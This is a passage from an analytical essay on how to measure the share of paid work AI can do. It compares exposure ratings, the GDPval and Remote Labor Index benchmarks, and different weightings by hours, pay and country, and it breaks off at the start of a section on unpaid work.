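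| 4 | Creating new knowledge that others can use | Sensing, moving and handling objects at once, under time pressure | The task needs a person by definition, as sworn testimony does |

Drafting a legal brief scores 3 for cognitive complexity and 0 for deployment difficulty. Sorting recycling by hand scores 1 and 3. Repairing a heating system involves both kinds of difficulty. Diagnosing the fault takes judgement but no physical contact, while the repair follows a procedure but has to be done in the cramped space around the boiler.

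Purely digital tasks take up 48.9% of American labour time. Excluding tasks that need specialist expertise or the creation of new knowledge leaves 44.7%. Also excluding tasks that the law or professional standards restrict leaves the headline figure of 40.2%. Regulated tasks take up 19.6% of all labour time, but most of them are also physical or need expertise, so removing every regulation would add only 4.5 points to the headline figure.

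Language models from three companies scored the tasks, and when they disagreed, each saw the others' reasoning. On about 9% of tasks, they initially disagreed over whether the work needed specialist expertise or only judgement. That boundary matters because Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga treat tasks with a cognitive score of up to 2 as within AI's reach and those with a score of 3 as beyond it.

The paper is also inconsistent about when tasks with a score of 2 come within AI's reach. Its abstract says they already are, but a later timeline puts the 40.2% about a year away and only 16.2% within reach "now", in March 2026.

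Like other exposure ratings, these figures include work that AI only speeds up. The regulatory scale likewise measures only whether the rules stop a licensed person from using AI. Most of a nurse's tasks get a low score on that scale because a nurse may use software to check drug interactions, even though the law still requires a nurse. A count based on the Charter's "highly autonomous" standard would have to exclude more regulated work.

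### Dropping the qualifier

In the example economy, the analysts, managers and professionals, and clerks work at desks. Together they work 2,000 hours a week, half of the total. AI can do 1,460 of those hours, which is 73% of desk work but 36.5% of all work. Someone who leaves out "desk" and reports that "AI can do 73% of work" overstates AI's share of all work by a factor of two.

The 36.5% understates AI's total share because it omits the 290 hours of work in shops, care, building and driving that AI can also do. Adding those hours gives the 43.75% from the earlier calculation. Dividing all 1,750 hours that AI can do by the 2,000 desk hours would give 87.5%, which is meaningless because the numerator includes work that the denominator leaves out.

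Counting cognitive work in every occupation gives a different result. Suppose that 40% of the hours in the two physical groups go to thinking, planning and talking, and that everything AI can do in those groups falls within that 40%. Together, the two groups then have 800 hours of cognitive work.

| What counts | Total hours | Hours AI can do | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk occupations | 2,000 | 1,460 | 73% |
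| Cognitive work in all occupations | 2,800 | 1,750 | 62.5% |
| All paid work | 4,000 | 1,750 | 43.75% |

Weighting by wages reduces the error, because desk workers earn more, but does not remove it. Measured by pay, AI can do 70.4% of desk work, and that work accounts for 48.2% of the whole wage bill.

This AI would still fall well short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because the 90% requirement applies to each non-physical occupation separately and the AI meets it only for the clerks. The definition excludes physical work but is otherwise much stricter than "most".

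Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's results could mislead readers in the same way. Tasks within AI's cognitive reach account for 91% of purely digital labour time (44.7 ÷ 48.9), so a careless writer could claim that AI can speed up 91% of all work.

### If AI did all remote work

In a column for the economics research network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman warned against reading a share of jobs as a share of output, partly because jobs that people can do from home and jobs that they can't are likely to depend on each other. For example, an architect can draw plans at home, but the plans are worth little if nobody can build the house.

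Barnett tried to estimate what would happen to American output if AI did all remote work. For his pessimistic case he chose an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between remote and other work, which gives a simple formula:

output = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of other work. Both are set to 1 at the start, so output also starts at 1. If AI makes R enormous, the first term approaches zero and output approaches a limit of 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, however many AI workers there are. Barnett assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other work, which raises N to about 1.26 and the limit to about 1.9, nearly double the starting output.

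In Barnett's optimistic case, which he considers more likely, the elasticity is 10. If remote work grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000, output grows by a factor of more than ten. Over a decade, that would mean growth of more than 25% a year.

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is that American output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, when about a third of workers switched to working from home. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones, most of which were between 1 and 3. He acknowledges that the small fall in output could instead mean that much more work could already be done remotely, and that people went to the office for a slight gain in productivity.

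A published reply objects that the tasks people moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they reveal little about surgery or bricklaying. Government spending also supported output that year. More fundamentally, the reply argues that an elasticity measured over small changes may not hold when remote work grows a thousandfold. It illustrates this with a model of one firm of accountants and one of bricklayers. At first, 34% of spending goes to remote work and the elasticity is about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. But the bricklayers can't replace bricklaying with more paperwork, so output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. With a constant elasticity of 10, it would grow about 300-fold.

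The two firms in the reply are made-up examples, so the 2.3 isn't a forecast. Still, the model shows that a high elasticity today is weak evidence for a tenfold expansion.

Another criticism in the reply is that the 34% figure counts all tasks as equally valuable, although remote work tends to pay more. Using Dingel and Neiman's estimate of 46% of wages instead raises the pessimistic formula's limit from about 1.5 to 1.85, before accounting for anyone changing jobs.

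### How far robots have come

Tasks that involve handling objects take up 36.3% of American labour time in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's data. Another 14.8% goes on tasks that require sensing or moving around but not handling anything. In their March 2026 review of robotics, they find that machines are already good at moving around. Amazon alone runs more than a million mobile robots.

Robots that handle objects in controlled settings are at an early commercial stage. Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, succeeds at 98% of its tasks at Amazon and costs an estimated $10 to $12 an hour, compared with $30 for a person. At a BMW plant, robots made by Figure AI loaded 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours and placed more than 99% of them correctly. But companies installed only about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, while tens of millions of Americans handle objects for a living.

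The main success in unpredictable settings is Waymo's driverless taxis, which provide more than 450,000 paid rides a week. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put driving in the same category as tasks such as picking strawberries and repairing vehicles. That seems odd, because a taxi has to avoid touching things rather than handle them, so Waymo's progress is weak evidence about automating roofing. Robots controlled by general-purpose AI models still have success rates 20% to 50% lower in unfamiliar situations. No commercial robot does the hardest physical tasks, which demand fast movement and handling at the same time, without a human operator.

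Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect robots to do some valuable tasks in unpredictable settings at commercial scale between 2029 and 2033, and a broad range of them between 2033 and 2038. They report that self-driving ability doubles about every 20 months, while AI's abilities in maths and coding double every three or four months. If those rates continue, the gap between AI's share of remote work and its share of all work will widen before it narrows.

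### Should physical work count?

The best reason to exclude physical work is to separate progress in software from progress in robotics. An AI system could be better than any human engineer but still unable to lift a box. A measure that includes both abilities will miss much of the improvement in engineering, which may matter more than robotics to someone worried about how quickly AI could speed up research.

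Remote work is also easier to test than physical work such as roofing, where a test requires a robot and a roof. A tester can give an AI system the same files, software and deadline as a person, then have someone compare the results without knowing which are the AI's. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use computer-based work for this reason.

The separation is imperfect. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, robots struggle in unpredictable settings mainly because their software can't yet handle enough unfamiliar situations. A count of remote work excludes this weakness, but Davidson's count of cognitive tasks includes it because the brain decides how to move.

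The main objection to excluding physical work is that the Charter's definition does not exclude it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists that definition alongside Google DeepMind's five levels of AGI, which refer to non-physical tasks. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* included physical tasks and excluded only those legally or culturally restricted to people. AI that did every remote task would cover only 34% of O*NET tasks by Barnett's labels, far below the survey's 90% threshold.

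The excluded work is also too large to ignore. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can't do from home make up 63% of American jobs and pay 54% of wages. Few people would say that AI had outperformed humans at most work if it couldn't do any of those jobs.

Forecasts of AGI that leave out physical work can be later than forecasts that include it, even though AI then has less to learn. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, using a definition that leaves out physical work, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the corresponding date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, was 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing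 definitions, but scope can't explain why the broader definition has the earlier date here. The two surveys used different panels, and the 2050 date may be later partly because experts could take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

The total for the Charter's phrase should include physical work. AI might still meet the standard without robots if work is weighted by pay. Purely digital tasks take up 48.9% of labour time, but they would account for about 58% of wages if they paid 45% more per hour than other tasks, the same premium as for the jobs Dingel and Neiman classify as doable from home.

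## What a benchmark score is a share of

Researchers increasingly test AI on samples of paid work. The resulting scores are shares of the benchmark's own tasks, although the percentages look like shares of the economy. How much of all paid work a score covers depends on how the testers chose the tasks and how much each one counts in the average.

Two such benchmarks appeared in autumn 2025. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best AI system matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard.

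### How OpenAI chose the work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of American GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They range from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together produced 75.7% of GDP. Construction and transport were too small to qualify.

From each sector, they chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. They had GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. Registered nurses qualified, even though their job involves so much physical care.

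People who worked in these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their past work. Each task consists of a request, usually with some files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. There are at least 30 tasks per occupation and 1,320 in total. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the headline scores are based on those.

A professional in the same occupation grades each task by ranking unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which made nine comparisons per task. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons that the model won or tied.

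Every task therefore counts equally, and each of the 44 occupations makes up 2.3% of the score. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but doing well at concierge work raises the score just as much as doing well at management. Pay helped determine which occupations OpenAI included but has no effect on the average.

### From a GDPval score to a share of pay

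Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, which is 32% of the $9.4 trillion that the Iceberg Index uses as the total wage value of American work. The true share is probably a little lower, because the index relies on median wages. The national accounts put wages and salaries at about $12.4 trillion (42.8% of an output of roughly $29 trillion), which would make the share 24%, but they include bonuses and other pay that occupational wage surveys omit. Since the $3 trillion comes from such a survey, 30% is a reasonable working figure.

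GDPval tests only part of each job, so a score of 80% would not show that a system could do 80% of this work, or 24% of all American work weighted by pay. OpenAI left out physical work, as well as tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or knowledge that is hard to write down. For example, GDPval doesn't test whether a system could do a sales manager's work of calming an angry customer. The 220 published tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 relevant O*NET tasks, or 14%. The score also ignores how much each occupation earns, though this is a smaller problem.

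Models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The average win rate is therefore higher when every task counts equally than when tasks are weighted by the hours they take.

Somebody also has to find out which 20% of the work failed. The published tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and checking a model's attempt took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the work would take if a professional let the model try once, checked the result and redid the task if it wasn't good enough:

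expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

Under this formula, GPT-5's win rate of 39% makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. A win rate of 80% would cut the expected time to about 194 minutes, a saving of 52% rather than 80%. The formula probably understates the saving, because a professional could often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

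### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price, so the results show what AI can do on its own.

Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded work that requires physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client or a long wait for results. They also excluded work that was hard to evaluate on their web platform, such as back-end programming. Most of the projects are samples of past work that they bought from Upwork freelancers. The benchmark's 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories and include architectural plans, animated videos, computer games and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

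Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass. The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5%, or six projects.

Because each project has a price, the results can also be weighted by money. All 240 projects together cost $143,991.

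| System | Projects completed | Share of projects | Value of completed projects | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Weighting by price cuts every score by more than half, because the systems mostly succeeded at cheap projects. It also moves GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4. But the systems succeeded at so few projects that one expensive project could change the order again.

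Two other measures include the AI's cost. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the total price of a set of projects if a buyer chooses the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI, for each one. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, "cost savings" is the average of a single system's percentage savings on each project. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI system can do only the first, for $10. The total price falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. But the average saving is 30%, because the 90% saving on the first project and the 0% savings on the other two are weighted equally, regardless of price.

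Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI criticised their drafts. They could also spend $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), compared with $30 in the original set-up. A system that spends $150 on a $200 project saves the client only a quarter of the price, but the automation rate counts it as a full success.

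### Why the scores were so far apart

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap can't come from testing different models.

Task length probably explains little of the gap between the two benchmarks, even though the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours and the median published GDPval task takes five. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

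The instructions also differ. GDPval requests explain what to produce and often where to find the data. When OpenAI cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Freelance briefs may leave more to the worker's judgement. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that their briefs contained enough information to finish the job, so the difference in instructions is unlikely to be the main reason either.

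GDPval's pass standard is stricter in one respect, because a model loses whenever the grader prefers the human's work, even if the model's work is usable. On the Remote Labor Index, slightly worse work can pass if a reasonable client would accept it. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the rest had counted as passes, GPT-5's score would have been roughly 80%. Using the more lenient standard for both benchmarks would therefore have widened the gap between their scores.

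The kind of work is therefore the most likely explanation. Many GDPval tasks produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while much of the Remote Labor Index is design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Evaluators found that 35.7% of the AI systems' freelance work was incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included writing reports and coding interactive charts, which are closer to the office work in GDPval.

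Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the systems they tested. Their results strongly support this for design and media projects, but their sample contains little of the work that accountants, managers and customer service staff do. GDPval covers many large office occupations, but only the parts of them that fit into a written request. Neither score estimates the share of remote work that AI can do, let alone the share of all work, much of which people can't do remotely.

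### Weighting GDPval by sector

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used the 220 published GDPval tasks to measure how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. They replaced the equal weights, because having five tasks per occupation says nothing about an occupation's size. Their weights combine sector GDP with employment:

occupation's weight = sector's share of GDP × (occupation's workers ÷ workers in all tested occupations in that sector)

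The nine sectors' shares of GDP are rescaled to add up to 100%. Professional services, for example, produce 8.1% of American GDP, which is 10.7% of the nine-sector total. Software developers are about 30% of the workers in the sector's five tested occupations, so their weight is 3.2%.

This method gives some small occupations a lot of weight. Government gets 14.9% of the total, but its five tested occupations don't include teachers or soldiers. As a result, 380,000 social workers have a weight of 3.8%, which is higher than the weight of the 1.65 million software developers, who together earn ten times as much. Real estate gets 18.2%, although much of that sector's output is rent.

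Zeinali and colleagues rejected wage-bill weights because their measure of value already includes wages. They value a successful task at the time an expert would need multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. Suppose equal numbers of lawyers and clerks work the same hours, lawyers earn $100 an hour and clerks earn $25, and AI completes a one-hour task in each occupation. The lawyer's task is worth four times as much as the clerk's. Wage-bill weights would multiply that ratio by four again, so law would contribute 16 times as much to the average as clerical work.

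This double counting affects averages of dollar values but not of win rates. A win rate contains no wages, so weighting it by pay counts pay only once. Wage-bill weights are therefore still suitable for estimating what share of work AI can do.

Zeinali and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters in practice. This table gives their success rates for GLM 5.2, a publicly available model from the company Z.ai, with weights based on GDP and on the pay figures that OpenAI reported:

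| Type of work | GDP-based weight | Share of pay | Tasks won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 19.7% | 32.7% | 79% |
| Health care | 6.1% | 13.7% | 28% |
| Business and finance | 12.4% | 13.4% | 57% |
| Office support | 13.9% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Sales | 20.2% | 10.2% | 55% |
| Software | 3.2% | 8.0% | 80% |
| Law | 1.5% | 4.6% | 60% |
| Everything else | 23.0% | 7.0% | 59% |
| Average success rate | 58% | 60% | |

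The averages are close because weighting by pay increases the shares of both management, where GLM 5.2 does well, and health care, where it does badly. Weighting by the number of workers gives 56%. These figures are approximate because an exact calculation would need a separate success rate for each occupation.

The success rates are less certain than the weights. An AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index did worse, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.25%. The success rates also depend on which humans AI has to match. GLM 5.2 succeeded only about half as often against experts who used AI themselves.

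### Reweighting a score

Anyone who wants to turn a benchmark score into a share of work can do it in three steps:

1. List the occupations and the parts of each job that the benchmark covers, and find the score for each one.
2. Average those scores using outside weights, such as total pay, instead of the number of test tasks.
3. Work out what share of all work the benchmark covers, and report the rest as untested.

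In the example economy, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks from analysts, managers and professionals, and clerks, and that these tasks represent their work fairly. AI's scores are 80%, 60% and 90%, so the headline score is 76.7%. Weighting the three groups by pay reduces it to 70.4%. Since these groups earn 68.5% of all wages, the full result is:

| Result | Share of all pay |
|---|---|
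| Work AI can do | 48.2% |
| Work AI can't do | 20.2% |
| Untested work | 31.5% |

Counting untested work as zero would put AI's share at 48.2%, just below one half. Assuming AI does as well on untested work as on tested work would put it at 70.4%. The true figure in the example is 52.4%, because AI can do a little of the work in shops, care, building and driving. Someone with only the benchmark results could conclude only that AI's share was between 48.2% and 79.7%.

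For GLM 5.2, the range is much wider. GDPval's occupations earn about 30% of American pay. If three fifths of that pay is for the kind of work GDPval tests, the benchmark covers 18% of all pay. With a success rate of 60%, GLM 5.2 can do work that earns about 11% of all pay and can't do work that earns another 7%. The other 82% is untested.

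## One country's workers or the world's

The Charter compares AI with "humans" and names no country, but GDPval's occupations and pay figures are American, and so are the O*NET tasks behind most exposure ratings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that O*NET is hard to apply to other countries, especially poor ones, because their occupations differ.

Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, fewer than one in twenty of the world's workers. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put 40.2% of American labour time within AI's reach, but they don't rate work done elsewhere. If people work similar hours everywhere, that 40.2% is less than 2% of the world's labour time.

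### The world's workforce

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, expects 186 million people to be unemployed in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force, according to UN News (2026). That implies about 3.6 billion people in work. About 2.1 billion of them work informally, usually without a formal contract, social insurance or much legal protection. The informal share is 90.2% in low-income countries and 83.4% in lower-middle-income ones, according to Macao News, which cites the same ILO report.

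The jobs themselves also differ. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, used ILO data to compare employment in 141 countries:

| Share of workers | United States | India | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks | 61% | 14% | 5% |
| Skilled farming, forestry and fishing | 0.4% | 35% | 73% |

The second row leaves out farm labourers and farm managers, whom the international classification puts in other groups, so agriculture's full share is higher in all three countries.

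Many people also work without a wage on a family farm or in a family shop. Altiorem's *World of work series* reports that these "contributing family workers" are 14.4% of employed women and 6.1% of employed men. Women hold about two fifths of the world's jobs, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth*, so family workers make up about 9% of all workers. That is more than 300 million people, or about twice the American workforce.

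The ILO expects employment to grow by 3.1% in low-income countries in 2026 but only 0.5% in upper-middle-income ones. If this continues, a world total weighted by workers will shift towards farming and informal work, much of which AI can't do.

### The ILO's two exposure indices

In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) made the ILO's first global estimate of how many jobs generative AI could affect. They used the international classification of occupations, which has 436 occupations and 3,123 tasks, and had GPT-4 score each task's automation potential from 0 to 1. In the 2025 journal version, Gmyrek and colleagues explain that they weighted all tasks in an occupation equally because labour surveys don't show how workers in each country divide their time.

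They then looked at the average score in each occupation and the standard deviation, which measures how much its tasks' scores vary. An occupation has "automation potential" if its average is above 0.6 and stays above 0.5 after subtracting the standard deviation. An occupation with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, qualifies because AI could do most of its tasks. An occupation has "augmentation potential" if its average is below 0.4 but adding the standard deviation takes it above 0.5. Most tasks in such a job are hard to automate, but a few are easy, so AI is more likely to help the worker than replace them.

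The ILO published a refined index in 2025. As Murugan and colleagues describe it, 1,640 workers judged the automation potential of 2,861 tasks from a Polish list of 29,753. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on the results predicted scores for the other tasks. The new index sorts exposed occupations into four levels. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, gives its worldwide results, and UN News (2025) gives those for rich and poor countries:

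| Share of jobs | Low-income countries | High-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First index: automation potential | 0.4% | 5.5% | about 2.3% |
| First index: augmentation potential | 10.4% | 13.4% | about 13% |
| Refined index: any exposure | 11% | 34% | about 25% |
| Refined index: highest exposure | – | – | 3.3% |

The world figures for the first index combine its separate results for men and women. Rich countries score higher in both indices mainly because they have more office jobs. In the first index, 82% of clerical tasks had at least medium exposure, a far higher share than in any other broad group of occupations.

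Each of these figures counts an occupation entirely or not at all, depending on whether it meets a threshold, so none of them is the share of work that AI can do. This method can exaggerate the gap between countries. By the first index, automation potential is about 14 times as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Murugan and colleagues instead averaged the refined index's scores across all workers, and the most exposed country, Luxembourg (0.37), scored only 2.6 times as high as the least exposed, Burundi (0.14). Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers contribute 69.3% of Burundi's score because there are so many of them, even though their work has low exposure.

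### The same job with different tasks

Both indices give an occupation the same score everywhere, although a bookkeeper in Warsaw may spend all day in accounting software while one in rural Burundi keeps a paper ledger and also serves customers.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, used skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do far fewer analytical tasks, even in occupations classed as highly exposed to AI. They conclude that the usual measures systematically overestimate exposure in those countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), by Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, adjusts for local tasks in 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment. Exposure in low-income countries is about 0.8 US standard deviations lower than in high-income ones, largely because people with the same occupation do different tasks.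 Lewandowski and colleagues report in a Polish summary that, by this measure, high-income countries have about 60% of the world's most exposed workers but only 16.5% of the least exposed.

Even when the task is the same, local conditions may prevent a firm from automating it. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether automating each of 18,797 O*NET tasks would be economically credible in each of 124 economies. When the model considered local conditions instead of American ones, 43.2% of the judgements for low-income economies changed from exposed to unexposed, compared with 6.7% for high-income economies.

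The ILO's researchers had also asked GPT-4 to score tasks separately for rich and poor countries, but found so little difference that they used the rich-country scores for all countries. The two studies probably disagree because the ILO's prompt was about what the technology could do, while Garg and colleagues also considered whether local firms had the equipment, digital records and reliable systems to use it. Garg and colleagues' ratings cover all automation, including simple rule-based software and robots, so they aren't estimates of AI's abilities.

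In 11 of 12 countries, the ratings from *Global Automation Atlas* predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did. But its headline results, from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, count every O*NET task equally, whether or not anybody in the country does it. The data used by Murugan and colleagues lack detailed employment figures for China. A world total that leaves China out could be badly wrong, because China has the highest percentage in *Global Automation Atlas* and several times as many workers as the United States.

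Some evidence suggests that even fixed ratings capture something real. National scores from Murugan and colleagues closely track how much people in each country use Claude and ChatGPT. However, the scores add almost nothing to predictions that already account for national income and the share of white-collar workers, so the ratings may measure little more than how common office jobs are.

### Adding a poorer region to the example

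Suppose the example economy is the richer of two regions. The other has 400 people who work 40 hours a week for $3 an hour, and AI can do 10% of their work. Counting them adds 16,000 hours and $48,000 a week to the total. AI can do 1,600 of those hours, which earn $4,800.

| Weights | Poorer region's share of the total | AI's share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 80% | 16.75% |
| Pay at market exchange rates | 27.0% | 41.0% |
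| Pay adjusted for purchasing power | 48.0% | 32.1% |

The last row adjusts for lower prices. A haircut or a room usually costs less in a poor country, so $3 buys more there than in a rich one. Statisticians estimate the difference by comparing the prices of similar goods and services in each country. If $3 in the poorer region buys as much as $7.50 in the richer one, the poorer region's pay counts as 2.5 times as much, or $120,000. AI can do work worth $80,150 of the combined $250,000, or 32.1%.

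Weighting by pay makes a world threshold resemble a rich-country threshold because the average hour in the richer region earns $32.50, nearly 11 times as much as the average hour in the poorer one. At market exchange rates, AI could reach half of the combined total if the share of the richer region's work it can do, measured by pay, rose from 52.4% to 65%, with no change in what it can do in the poorer region. With the purchasing-power adjustment, that share would have to rise to 87%. Measured by hours, AI could do every job in the richer region and still reach only 28% of the total.

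Errors in the ratings for poor countries therefore matter less when work is weighted by pay. If AI could really do only 5% of the poorer region's work, the share of total hours it could do would fall by almost a quarter, to 12.75%, but the share of total pay at market rates would fall only to 39.6%. Weighting by pay makes the result easier to calculate, but for the uncomfortable reason that most of the people counted hardly affect it.

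In India, white-collar workers are 14% of the workforce, but Murugan and colleagues estimate that they earn 30.4% of the wage bill. In the United States, white-collar workers earn 74.2% of the wage bill. After adjusting for prices, the average monthly white-collar wage is $7,778 in the United States and $1,740 in India, so when work is weighted by wages, a month of white-collar work in India counts for less than a quarter as much as a month in the United States.

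Market exchange rates suit a calculation of how much firms could spend on AI instead of workers, since AI companies charge in actual dollars. They are less suitable for measuring work. If the poorer region's currency lost a fifth of its value, AI's share would rise from 41.0% to 42.7% without anyone's job changing. Purchasing-power weights largely avoid this problem and come closer to measuring what the work provides, but they rely on price surveys, which are hard to do well when people in different countries buy different things.

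### Income from a farm or a shop

Many of the world's workers have no wage to use as a weight. A farmer, like the American plumber with his own van, earns what national accountants call mixed income, which combines pay for her work with a return on her land, tools and animals. The American method described earlier, which assigns the self-employed the same hourly pay as employees, is riskier in a poor country. If the few employees there mostly work for the government or large firms, their pay is a bad guide to what a smallholder's labour earns.

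Suppose half of the poorer region's workers in the example are farmers with a mixed income of $3 an hour. If all of it counts as pay, AI's share of the combined total is 41.0% at market exchange rates. If a third of it is a return on land and animals, their pay is $2 an hour and AI's share rises to 42.4%. A wage survey that covers only employees would leave the farmers out and raise AI's share to 45.8%. The same omission would have a greater effect on the share of hours, raising it from 16.75% to 21.25%.

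Wage data can also misrepresent family workers. If four relatives work on a farm and only one receives the income, the data could show one person with high hourly pay and three who earn nothing. It is more sensible to divide the farm's labour income by everyone's hours. Unlike housework, this work is already counted in employment statistics and its income is already in the accounts, so the income only needs to be divided among the workers.

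### When people cost less than machines

Low wages affect the numerator as well as the weights. The warehouse robot Digit is much cheaper than an American worker, but its running cost of $10 to $12 an hour is three or four times the wage in the poorer region. A firm there would keep its workers even if the robot were slightly better at the job.

Whether the robot "outperforms" them depends on whether the test includes cost. AI Impacts' survey questions require machines to be cheaper as well as better, so the robot would fail in the poorer region. The Forecasting Research Institute allows up to five times the cost of a person. If that allowance also applied to physical work, the robot would pass in both regions.

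Software can have the same problem. Suppose AI costs $5 for each hour of work it replaces. That is less than the lowest wage in the richer region, $15, but more than any wage in the poorer one. A test that requires AI to be cheaper than workers would therefore exclude the 10% of the poorer region's work that AI can do. AI's share of all hours would fall from 16.75% to 8.75%, and its share of pay at market rates from 41.0% to 38.3%.

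A cost test has odd consequences if the total covers the world. Machines could start to count as outperforming people because wages had risen, and people could regain their jobs by accepting a pay cut. For the Charter's phrase, it makes more sense to judge the quality of the work first and report separately how much of it AI could do for less than the local wage.

Poor infrastructure raises a similar issue. Gmyrek and colleagues note that 2.7 billion people had no internet access in 2022, and that 49% of registered firms in developing countries had power cuts, on average 4.5 days a month for four hours at a time. These problems would delay the use of AI, but they are hardly evidence that people are better at the work. A forecast of jobs should account for them, but a test of AI's abilities should assume a working computer.

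### Choosing between a national and a global total

Better data are available for a national total than for a world total. The world employment figures that Murugan and colleagues use have only 40 broad categories, one of which combines lawyers with musicians. American data cover hundreds of occupations, with tasks, hours and wages for most of them. Anyone writing a contract also has good reason to prefer an official series from one country, because both sides can look up the result and don't have to agree on an exchange rate.

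National figures are also more useful for most policy. A government that wants to know how many people may need retraining or unemployment benefits needs figures for its own workforce. But its citizens may also depend on work done abroad. In 2024, workers abroad sent Tajikistan money equal to 47.9% of its GDP, mostly from Russia. Murugan and colleagues find that Tajikistan's own workforce has low exposure to AI, but that including this income raises the country's exposure to about the level of Russia's. A total based only on jobs in Tajikistan would miss the risk to families who receive this money.

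The argument for a global total is that the Charter refers to humans in general. A system that could do most American work, but little of what farmers do in Mozambique or street traders do in India, would outperform people at most work in one unusually rich country. OpenAI also says that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so it would be strange to leave out most people's work when deciding whether AGI exists.

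The Charter's phrase therefore needs a worldwide total, even though the data are worse. Purchasing-power weights are the best choice if value is measured by pay. The share of hours should appear beside the result to show how much the answer depends on rich countries. Someone with only American data can still make a useful claim, but it should be about "most economically valuable work in the United States".

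## Counting unpaid household, care and volunteer work

World employment figures count a woman who works without pay in the family shop as employed, but leave out the hours she spends cooking for the same family. All the totals so far also exclude those hours. In many countries people spend about as much time on unpaid work as on paid work, so including it could change AI's share more than switching from hours to wages does.

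### What counts as work

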